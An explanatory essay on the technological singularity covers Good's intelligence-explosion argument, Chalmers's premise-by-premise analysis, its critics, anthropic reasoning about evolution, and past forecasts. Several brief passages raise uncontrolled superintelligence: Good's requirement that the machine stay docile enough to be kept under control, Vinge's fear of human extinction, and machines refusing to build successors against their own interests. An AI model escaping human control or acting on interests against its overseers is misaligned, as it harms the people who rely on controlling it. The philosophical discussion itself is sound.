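# The technological singularity: the promise and danger of an intelligence explosion

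## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become better than people at designing intelligent machines, the machines they design are even better designers, and intelligence quickly rises far above any human's. This rise is called an "intelligence explosion". The hopes and fears about it are about as old as the idea. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once people used a good enough machine to design a better one. He thought it could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

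In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the reasoning premise by premise, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. The central inference is Good's, but much of the vocabulary that philosophers now use for the subject comes from Chalmers's paper.

### Good's argument

The widely quoted passage comes from a later and longer work, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; Chalmers and others date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence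 far behind.

Chalmers spells out the step that makes this a chain. Suppose people build a machine that designs better than they do. It can then build something better than the best machine people could build. But it is itself a machine that people built, so it can build something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to the one after that. (This gives each machine the capacity to build a better successor. Whether each machine uses that capacity, and how large the improvements are, the reasoning leaves open.)

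Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers ends his quotation there, but Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is important because a machine that is not docile would also be a last invention, with much worse consequences for people. Good was not a pessimist, though. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which counts against his forecasting but not against his inference about what such a machine would lead to.

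### The speed explosion

Good's argument, which is about how intelligent machines become, is often conflated with a second argument about how fast they think. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that human researchers were halving the price of computing power about every four years. He reasoned that if an equal number of equally capable machines joined them, the price would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more machine researchers, who would shorten the halving time again.

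Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, put a simplified version into a few lines in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. Let computing speed double every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers themselves experience them. Once the researchers are machines, each doubling in speed also doubles how much subjective time they get through in a calendar year. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

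$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

The sum never passes four, however many terms it has. After $n$ doublings, the machines run $2^n$ times as fast as at the start, and $4/2^n$ years remain until the four-year mark. They are about a thousand times faster after ten doublings, with a day and a half left, and about a million times faster after twenty, with two minutes left. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into the four years.

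Solomonoff's own model is less tidy and has money in it. Let $c$ be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

The first equation makes the community grow with the money spent and with what the money buys. The second makes computing get cheaper faster as the community grows. (The constant $A$ is $\ln 2/4$, which reproduces the four-year trend if $c$ stays at 1.) Starting from $c = x = 1$, the two combine into

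$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

and the $c^2$ is what matters. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself gets very large but is finite on every date. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square reaches infinity on a particular date. With $R = 0.1$, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, that date comes about eleven years after the start. On Solomonoff's guesses about hardware prices the clock would start about forty years after he wrote, which puts his "infinity point" in the mid-2030s.

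He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a hundredfold growth in the research community over those eleven years. Chalmers also rejects the infinity. Relativity and quantum mechanics rule out endless doublings, and so would a classical universe with finite energy, because finite energy and time cannot produce infinite computation.

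Physics sets a limit on the doublings, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are close to it. The argument also doesn't need the doublings to continue forever, since twenty of them would make the machines a million times faster. The more serious doubt is whether the doublings would get that far. Solomonoff pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving (vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits), and that for technologies not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

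Speed also differs from intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Under Chalmers's definitions, a machine does not count as more intelligent just because it runs faster. So a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. The same mind could run faster and faster, or each generation could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to build its successor.

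Chalmers thinks gains in speed and intelligence work especially well together. In his example, every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. By the twentieth generation, speed has increased a millionfold and intelligence nearly sevenfold, so most of the early change comes from speed. The intelligence figure assumes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a meaning.

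### Three uses of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. The term's use for human history goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam, in the 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who brought the word into its present use in a 1983 opinion article, used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which "our models must be discarded". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used it to mean a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

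These are different claims, and Yudkowsky complained about people mashing them together. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted the talk of a singularity into three schools:

- *Accelerating change* (Kurzweil). Technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision.
- *Event horizon* (Vinge). Minds above the human level will make a future different in kind from the past. In its strong form, nobody can predict that future at all, since predicting what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as good.
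- *Intelligence explosion* (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In its strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process hits physical limits.

The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Extending today's curves to 2099 means predicting a future that is unpredictable according to Vinge's strong claim. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines that think at the speed of transistors have taken over the research. Vinge himself doesn't fit neatly into this sorting. His essay also describes machines creating still more intelligent machines on ever shorter time scales, and it allows for routes to superhuman intelligence other than a thinking computer,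 such as computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

Chalmers makes a similar distinction. "Singularity" in the loose sense means ever faster change with unpredictable results, and in a very strict sense it means that speed and intelligence both go to infinity. He uses the word only in a moderate sense, which he calls the core sense, to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not speed also explodes or anything becomes infinite. A singularity in this sense can be finite and even partly predictable, which makes it easier to assess whether it would be good.

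More recent writers distinguish types of intelligence explosion by what drives them, though all involve the recursion Good described. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes one that needs only better AI software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs improvements in chip production as well. The first has the shortest delays and the third has the longest, because it requires building new factories.

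### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average person. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that AI will come, that AI+ will follow from it, and that AI++ will follow from AI+, unless something keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

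"AI" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, where it includes chess programs and spam filters. The middle label, AI+, also changes Good's starting point. Good began with a machine that *far* surpasses every human, which is most of the way to superintelligence before the explosion starts. AI+ need only be slightly better than the best human, so the argument assumes less at the start but has to explain more of the progress to superintelligence.

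The labels assume that intelligence exists and can be compared between very different systems. Chalmers knows that many people deny this, so he treats the assumption as a simplification and later tries to do without it. He also defines intelligence here by behaviour. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious or *really* understood anything, which are separate questions.

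### Chalmers's paper and its critics

Chalmers had been thinking about the idea since he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University in the early 1990s. The paper grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it in 2010. Academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books, perhaps because it sounded so speculative, and Chalmers thought this was a shame given the stakes. He lists possible benefits such as a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. The dangers he describes include an end to the human race, an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet. The paper then discusses whether an explosion will happen, how people might steer it towards a good outcome, and what place humans could have afterwards,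 including whether someone could survive having their mind transferred from a brain to a computer, known as uploading.

In 2012 the journal ran a symposium of 26 commentaries. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, gives a rough count of where they stood. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely. Another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholly so. (That makes 25. He does not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote mainly about consciousness.)

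The four endorsers were three AI researchers (Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kurzweil, whom Chalmers counts as one) and a physicist, Frank Tipler. None of the nine philosophers was among them, though five wrote sympathetically. Two of the eight AI researchers, Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, were among the complete sceptics.

This tally is worth very little as a poll, because it covers only people interested enough in the question to write about it, and Chalmers, whose work they were commenting on, sorted them himself. It is better evidence of where the discussion lacked coverage or detail. By his count, about twelve of the pieces dealt mainly with whether a singularity or AI would come at all, and only three with how to handle one. He found that three of the seven complete sceptics engaged his premises in detail.

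### Good for whom?

People who agreed on every fact about a world after the singularity could still disagree about whether to want it. Chalmers distinguishes between the agent-relative and agent-neutral value of such a world. *Agent-relative* value is how good it would be from a particular person's standpoint, for them and those they care about. *Agent-neutral* value is how good it is that such a world exists, from no particular person's standpoint.

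What is good or bad for humans is often also good or bad from a neutral standpoint. Ending disease would be good from both standpoints, and destroying all sentient life would be bad from both. The two could differ if nonhuman systems replaced humanity altogether. That would plausibly be bad for humans, but if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, as some philosophers hold, there is a case that the new world would be better from the neutral standpoint. Smaller conflicts could arise without anyone dying. For example, great scientific progress might be good in itself but leave a human scientist feeling that her work had become pointless. Chalmers does not try to settle these cases.

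People respond to the singularity with, roughly, hope, fear or doubt. The hopeful think that more intelligence would solve most of the problems people have failed to solve, and Good even thought human survival depended on it. Vinge, one of the fearful, thought that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. A person can feel both hope and fear, as Good did in 1959, because both depend on believing that the machines would be powerful enough to matter.

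Doubters question that shared assumption. Some think the explosion will not happen. Others think it deserves less attention than more immediate problems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his symposium piece that our dependence on the internet is one such problem. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important, and that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

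## Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will come unless something stops it

Chalmers starts with a version that has only two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He then splits the claim about AI+ into two steps, and adds time limits and an escape clause:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
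3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers calls the claim that there will be AI the *equivalence* premise, because that AI would match human intelligence. The step from AI to AI+ is the *extension* premise, and the step from AI+ to AI++ is the *amplification* premise. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" means the sum of these spans, give or take an extra century or so. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he chooses longer spans to make the premises easier to defend. The premises are therefore consistent with human-level AI being eighty years away.

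The economist Robin Hanson objected in the 2012 symposium that the conclusion is too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might get people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near a gap like the one between a human and a mouse. The argument's time limits are loose, but they are still too short for gains at this rate to produce superintelligence.

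A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war that destroyed the chip industry would be one. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, one of the premises would be false, but that would not count as a defeater. The distinction is important because "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" is close to trivial if "something" can be anything.

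### Copying the brain

Chalmers has two arguments for the equivalence premise. The one he came to rely on is about brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

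"Machine" here means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain appears to be one. The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain rests on the idea that a simulation can in principle follow physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and on the fact that biologists can steadily understand and simulate more. The claim that an emulation would be AI is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

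Critics of AI reject different premises of this argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and Lucas thought a person could always see that the statement a given machine couldn't prove was true. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but his reply doesn't depend on that, because his premises don't require AI to be a computer program. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus allows that it may work by processes below the level of rules and symbols. On either view the brain is still a mechanism, and engineers could try to build something else that uses the same mechanism.

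I think this reply works for the equivalence premise, but it makes the next premise harder.

If the first AI were a device that used poorly understood quantum processes, the history of software would be a bad guide to how quickly anyone could improve it.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that an emulation might behave just like a person and have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside because he defines intelligence by behaviour. He takes more seriously the view that the brain's behaviour depends partly on nonphysical processes that nobody can emulate or create. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind, though he doesn't rule it out.

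Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher in the symposium, tried to refute the argument with the theory of computation. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, cannot solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that a machine at the Turing level can never create one above that level, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also held that humans are above the Turing level, which would put even AI out of reach.

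Chalmers answers that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. If humans are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and there is no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of that level. This seems enough to answer the main argument, since AI++ only has to be far more intelligent than people and need not solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. Chalmers adds that the theorem covers only machines working with their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could manipulate matter might assemble a device above the Turing level, if physics allows such devices. If humans are above that level, physics does allow them, and engineers could try to use the same processes.

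The computer scientist William Rapaport, who opposes Bringsjord in a planned debate book, argues in his draft, *Will AI Succeed?*, that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. No such proof is generally accepted, unlike the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. This removes a reason to think AI is impossible, but it doesn't give a reason to expect AI within a given time.

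Several of the symposium's sceptics thought that AI would lack something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought it was understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information-processing. If intelligence is understanding, the emulation argument gives the same reason to expect machines that understand. If intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can build robots, or simulate a brain along with its surroundings. Simulating the surroundings takes more computing power but doesn't change the argument.

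Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time the argument allows. Chalmers replied with a rough schedule. He expects good simulations of individual cells, their connections and how those connections change by 2100. He allows another century for whatever is left of the neurons' internal structure and the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and environment. He admits that these are guesses. The argument depends heavily on allowing "centuries", because on this schedule emulation might not produce AI until about 2300.

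### Evolution and luck

The other argument for the equivalence premise starts from the fact that intelligence already exists:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers noted that one could object that evolution needed enormous luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, showed why this is hard to rule out. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet will still find that evolution produced them, just as they would if it happened on most planets with life. Anyone able to ask how hard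 it was for intelligence to evolve will find that it did evolve on their planet, so this finding may give them no evidence about how hard it was.

Whether it tells them anything depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from your own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as though you were a random draw from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is

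$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in your situation. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads. Learning the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are then equally likely.

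The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh any evidence biologists could find. But it also makes you certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, if you gave that any chance to begin with. People who find this absurd will want evidence about evolution itself.

Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence is useful only if observers were not bound to see it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. Our existence guarantees only that our own line produced intelligence, so these other cases are evidence against the idea that getting from simple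 nervous systems to clever animals is extremely unlikely. They don't cover the step from clever animals to people, which has no second example, or the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once.

The timing of evolution is also informative. Call a step *hard* if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs $n$ hard steps in a row, the chance of finishing them by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. So among planets that finish within a habitable period $t_0$, the share that finish by an earlier time $t_e$ is about

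$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n$$

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce intelligent life and probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only about a fifth of successful planets would have finished so early, and with twenty only about 1% would. This is strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps, but it is very little evidence of how hard each one was. On the planets where it happened in time, a step that would normally take a trillion years looks the same as one that would normally take ten billion.

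Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption. They are less hopeful about rerunning evolution on a computer. Simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of animals within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time performed $10^{16}$. (Their inputs seem to give $10^{34}$ for the lower figure.) Computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so after a century they would be about $10^{15}$ times faster, still just short of even $10^{31}$. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$.

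Chalmers has some sympathy for the self-indication assumption and agrees about octopuses. He still gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation to support the equivalence premise.

### Extendible methods

The argument for the extension premise begins with the observation that computer products quickly become obsolete. Chalmers expects the same of human-level AI:

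1. If there is AI, its makers will have used an extendible method.
2. If they used an extendible method, people will be able to extend it soon after.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will come soon after AI.

An *extendible method* is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make children more intelligent, though genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate only brings it closer to the same person.

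The two premises are in some tension, because emulation is Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI but is one of the methods that don't clearly lead to AI+. He argues that emulation would help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and use them to learn how thinking works. That seems plausible, but it is a further claim about what researchers would discover, and the idea that products get better by routine improvement doesn't support it. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible without that help, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm and run it for longer.

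Chalmers says that the other steps follow from the definition of "extendible", but this leaves out a condition. AI only has to match an average person, while AI+ has to beat the best one, so the improvements have to cover that whole range of human ability. A method could be easy to improve at first and then stop improving partway through the range. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible forever. Chalmers answered that the argument needs only a small, finite amount of extension, which is right as long as that amount covers the range.

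An opponent could also say that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, that no easy path leads upwards, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at our own level. Chalmers finds none of these likely but doesn't claim to refute them. Greater-than-human intelligence could also come without human-level AI, through drugs, surgery or brain implants. He counts a person with an implant as partly artificial, so a person with an implant who was intelligent enough would be AI+. He expects the biological part to limit speed and perhaps ability, so enhanced brains would be at most the first stage of an explosion.

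### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise has to get from a machine slightly better than the best human to one that is far better. Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction, which establishes something for every number by showing that it holds for 1 and that it passes from each number to the next. Call the first AI+ $\text{AI}_1$ and its creator $\text{AI}_0$. Let $\delta$ be the gap in intelligence between them. Each later $\text{AI}_{n+1}$ is a system that $\text{AI}_n$ creates and that is more intelligent than its creator by at least $\delta$. Then:

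1. If there is AI+, there is an $\text{AI}_1$.
2. For every $n$ above 0, if there is an $\text{AI}_n$, then absent defeaters there will be an $\text{AI}_{n+1}$.
3. If there is an $\text{AI}_n$ for every $n$, there will be AI++.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The minimum step is there to stop the gains from dwindling to nothing. But writing $\delta$ into the definition of $\text{AI}_{n+1}$ doesn't show that such a system will exist. For that, Chalmers needs a substantive claim, the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Write $x_n$ for the intelligence of $\text{AI}_n$ and $D(x)$ for the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence $x$ can create. If $\delta$ is a ratio, the thesis says that a designer $\delta$ times as intelligent can create a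 system at least $\delta$ times as intelligent. So

$$D(x_n) \ge \delta \, D(x_{n-1}) \ge \delta \, x_n$$

The second inequality holds because $\text{AI}_{n-1}$ created $\text{AI}_n$, so the best system it could create was at least as intelligent as $\text{AI}_n$. Each generation can therefore create a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same factor, and after $n$ generations intelligence is at least $\delta^n$ times its starting level.

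Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and that AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence. Starting from the human level, it takes 49 generations to reach AI++, since $1.1^{48} \approx 97$ and $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. With gains of 50% it takes 12, and with gains of 2% it takes 233. If the gain $\delta$ were a fixed amount, equal to a tenth of the starting level, it would take 990. This is why Chalmers suggests treating $\delta$ as a ratio.

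In this example, "soon after" requires short generations. At one year each, 49 generations fit into five decades, but at two years each they take almost a century, which is too slow for the premise as Chalmers states it. The induction doesn't establish how long a generation takes, so Chalmers gets the speed from a further assumption that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than brains do.

The proportionality thesis needs to hold only for machines of a certain type, provided that people can build one and that each can build another of the same type. It also needs to hold only for enough generations, which is 49 in the example. But it could fail even within that range. There may be an upper limit on intelligence, more intelligent machines may not be better designers, or each gain may be smaller than the one before. Assessing this last possibility requires evidence about research as well as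 argument.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a teacher who is better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so this superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would soon limit progress. He thinks a defender of the singularity can say that designing AI is different in both respects. AI designers can change the brain itself, which seems like an important difference. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. The proportionality thesis also has to be true of AI design in particular. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of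 the 26 commentaries focused on that thesis.

There is also a problem with the scale. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Chalmers therefore restricts it to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what is more intelligent than what. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be centred on humans and so will distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still be enormously significant. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't tell us what "10% more intelligent" means far above the human range. (He also gives a version of the argument that does without a single quantity called intelligence.)

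### What could stop it

Even if all three premises are true, defeaters could prevent superintelligence. Chalmers reasons that someone with a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and the circumstances are good enough, so defeaters are either *motivational* or *situational*. Either kind could appear before AI, between AI and AI+, or after AI+.

Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. A world war could end technological progress, and so could an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, or a disaster that the machines themselves caused. Shortages are a more ordinary threat, as most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or something else. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he expects AI+ to find more. (He admits that the line between lacking the resources to use a capacity and lacking the capacity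 is blurry. A critic could therefore count a severe shortage of computer chips as a failure of the amplification premise.)

Motivational defeaters are unwillingness and deliberate prevention. People might lose interest in building AI or decide to stop each other from building it. The machines might also refuse to build more intelligent successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that such successors would not be in their interests. Chalmers agrees that a single AI+ that strongly wanted to create better AI may be enough to overcome these obstacles if it comes first, but if other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to control it. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he doesn't think it obvious that there will be any.

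The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, argued that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because it implies that the singularity has already happened. As Chalmers reports the argument, superintelligent beings would run so many simulations of people that we are probably in one. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations probably run with nobody watching, as scientists' simulations do now, and that their makers could prevent anything from leaking out. Even if Prinz is right, he has described a defeater, which the argument allows for. His more mundane suggestion that disease, environmental destruction or weapons will destroy us first also describes a defeater.

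### The dates so far

In 2010 Chalmers collected several forecasts, all much bolder than his own "within centuries". Their targets differ, so a hit for one would not be a hit for all:

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | A singularity | By 2021 | Wrong, and he had abandoned it by 2010 |
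| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | About four years left |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | By 2030 | About four years left |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI | Probably not before 2040, but more likely than not before 2100 | Open |

Chalmers distrusted the early dates because some of them extrapolated from hardware, and he thought the bottleneck was software. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also thought the long history of failed predictions in AI should make people more cautious. Two of the four bold forecasts have now failed, which supports his caution. His view of hardware looks weaker, since recent progress has come from learning algorithms trained with enormous amounts of computing power.

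It may be hard to agree on when AI in Chalmers's sense has arrived. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that software was already superhuman in many fields, and that machines were unlikely to reach the human level in everything at once, except perhaps by closely emulating brains. AI has since developed in roughly this uneven way. A system can be far better than the average person at mathematics and worse at something else, so a single number for its intelligence leaves out most of what matters.

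Machine learning has made the equivalence premise easier to accept, and it avoids most of the objections to that premise. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued in the symposium that building a greater-than-human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that machine learning might take a route quite different from the human one. Engineers have since trained systems that write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, without emulating a brain or having a complete theory of how people think.

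The extension premise has probably gained the most support. Its weak point was that the first AI might come from a method that was hard to improve, but engineers continually improve the method that has got furthest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and has been hours for later models. The tasks are mostly in software, and completing longer ones is not the same as having greater general intelligence. But the results show that the method kept producing more capable systems as people extended it.

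This record gives much less support to the amplification premise. People directed most of the work behind those gains, so they are mainly evidence of what human designers can do with more computing power and better algorithms. The proportionality thesis is about how design ability changes when the designers themselves become more intelligent. Progress that rose under human designers could continue on the same curve, speed up or level off once machines took over the design work.

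## What a greater-than-human intelligence might solve

Most of the hopeful case is in Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. A machine that can invent vaccines could produce one for malaria and then move on to other diseases. The ability to produce solutions is worth more than any one solution, as long as the problems can be solved by thinking and the machine is working on them for us.

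In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem in creating a greater-than-human intelligence was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could reach the level of a human baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. After that, science would develop far faster than ever before, with medicine making "giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and would be well worth the money.

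Good also described a less exciting outcome, in which machine intelligence hits a ceiling. The machines would still transform research by retrieving information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry very fast, though most of it would look uninspired beside the work of gifted people. That is close to what language models could do in the early 2020s. Good thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

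In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology people can already foresee. His examples include space travel, fine control over human moods, an end to ageing and disease, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, so the same ability would be valuable in both medicine and war.

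In 2005, Kurzweil argued that medicine and manufacturing were becoming information technologies and would start to improve as fast as computers had. He expected genetics to let doctors reprogram the body, nanotechnology to let engineers build things molecule by molecule, and AI to speed up both. He dated the singularity to 2045 and kept that date in a 2024 sequel. Chalmers pointed out that Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2030, depended on when people could emulate a whole brain, and he thought most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic. AI has since advanced without emulating a brain, so Kurzweil could still be right about 2030 even if brain emulation takes longer than he expected.

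### Disease and ageing

The most detailed recent forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience and runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work on its own for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

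Each of these copies would be AI+ in Chalmers's terms, but well short of AI++. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will have less effect than people imagine, because things other than intelligence will limit progress. So his hopes could come true even if the amplification premise is false.

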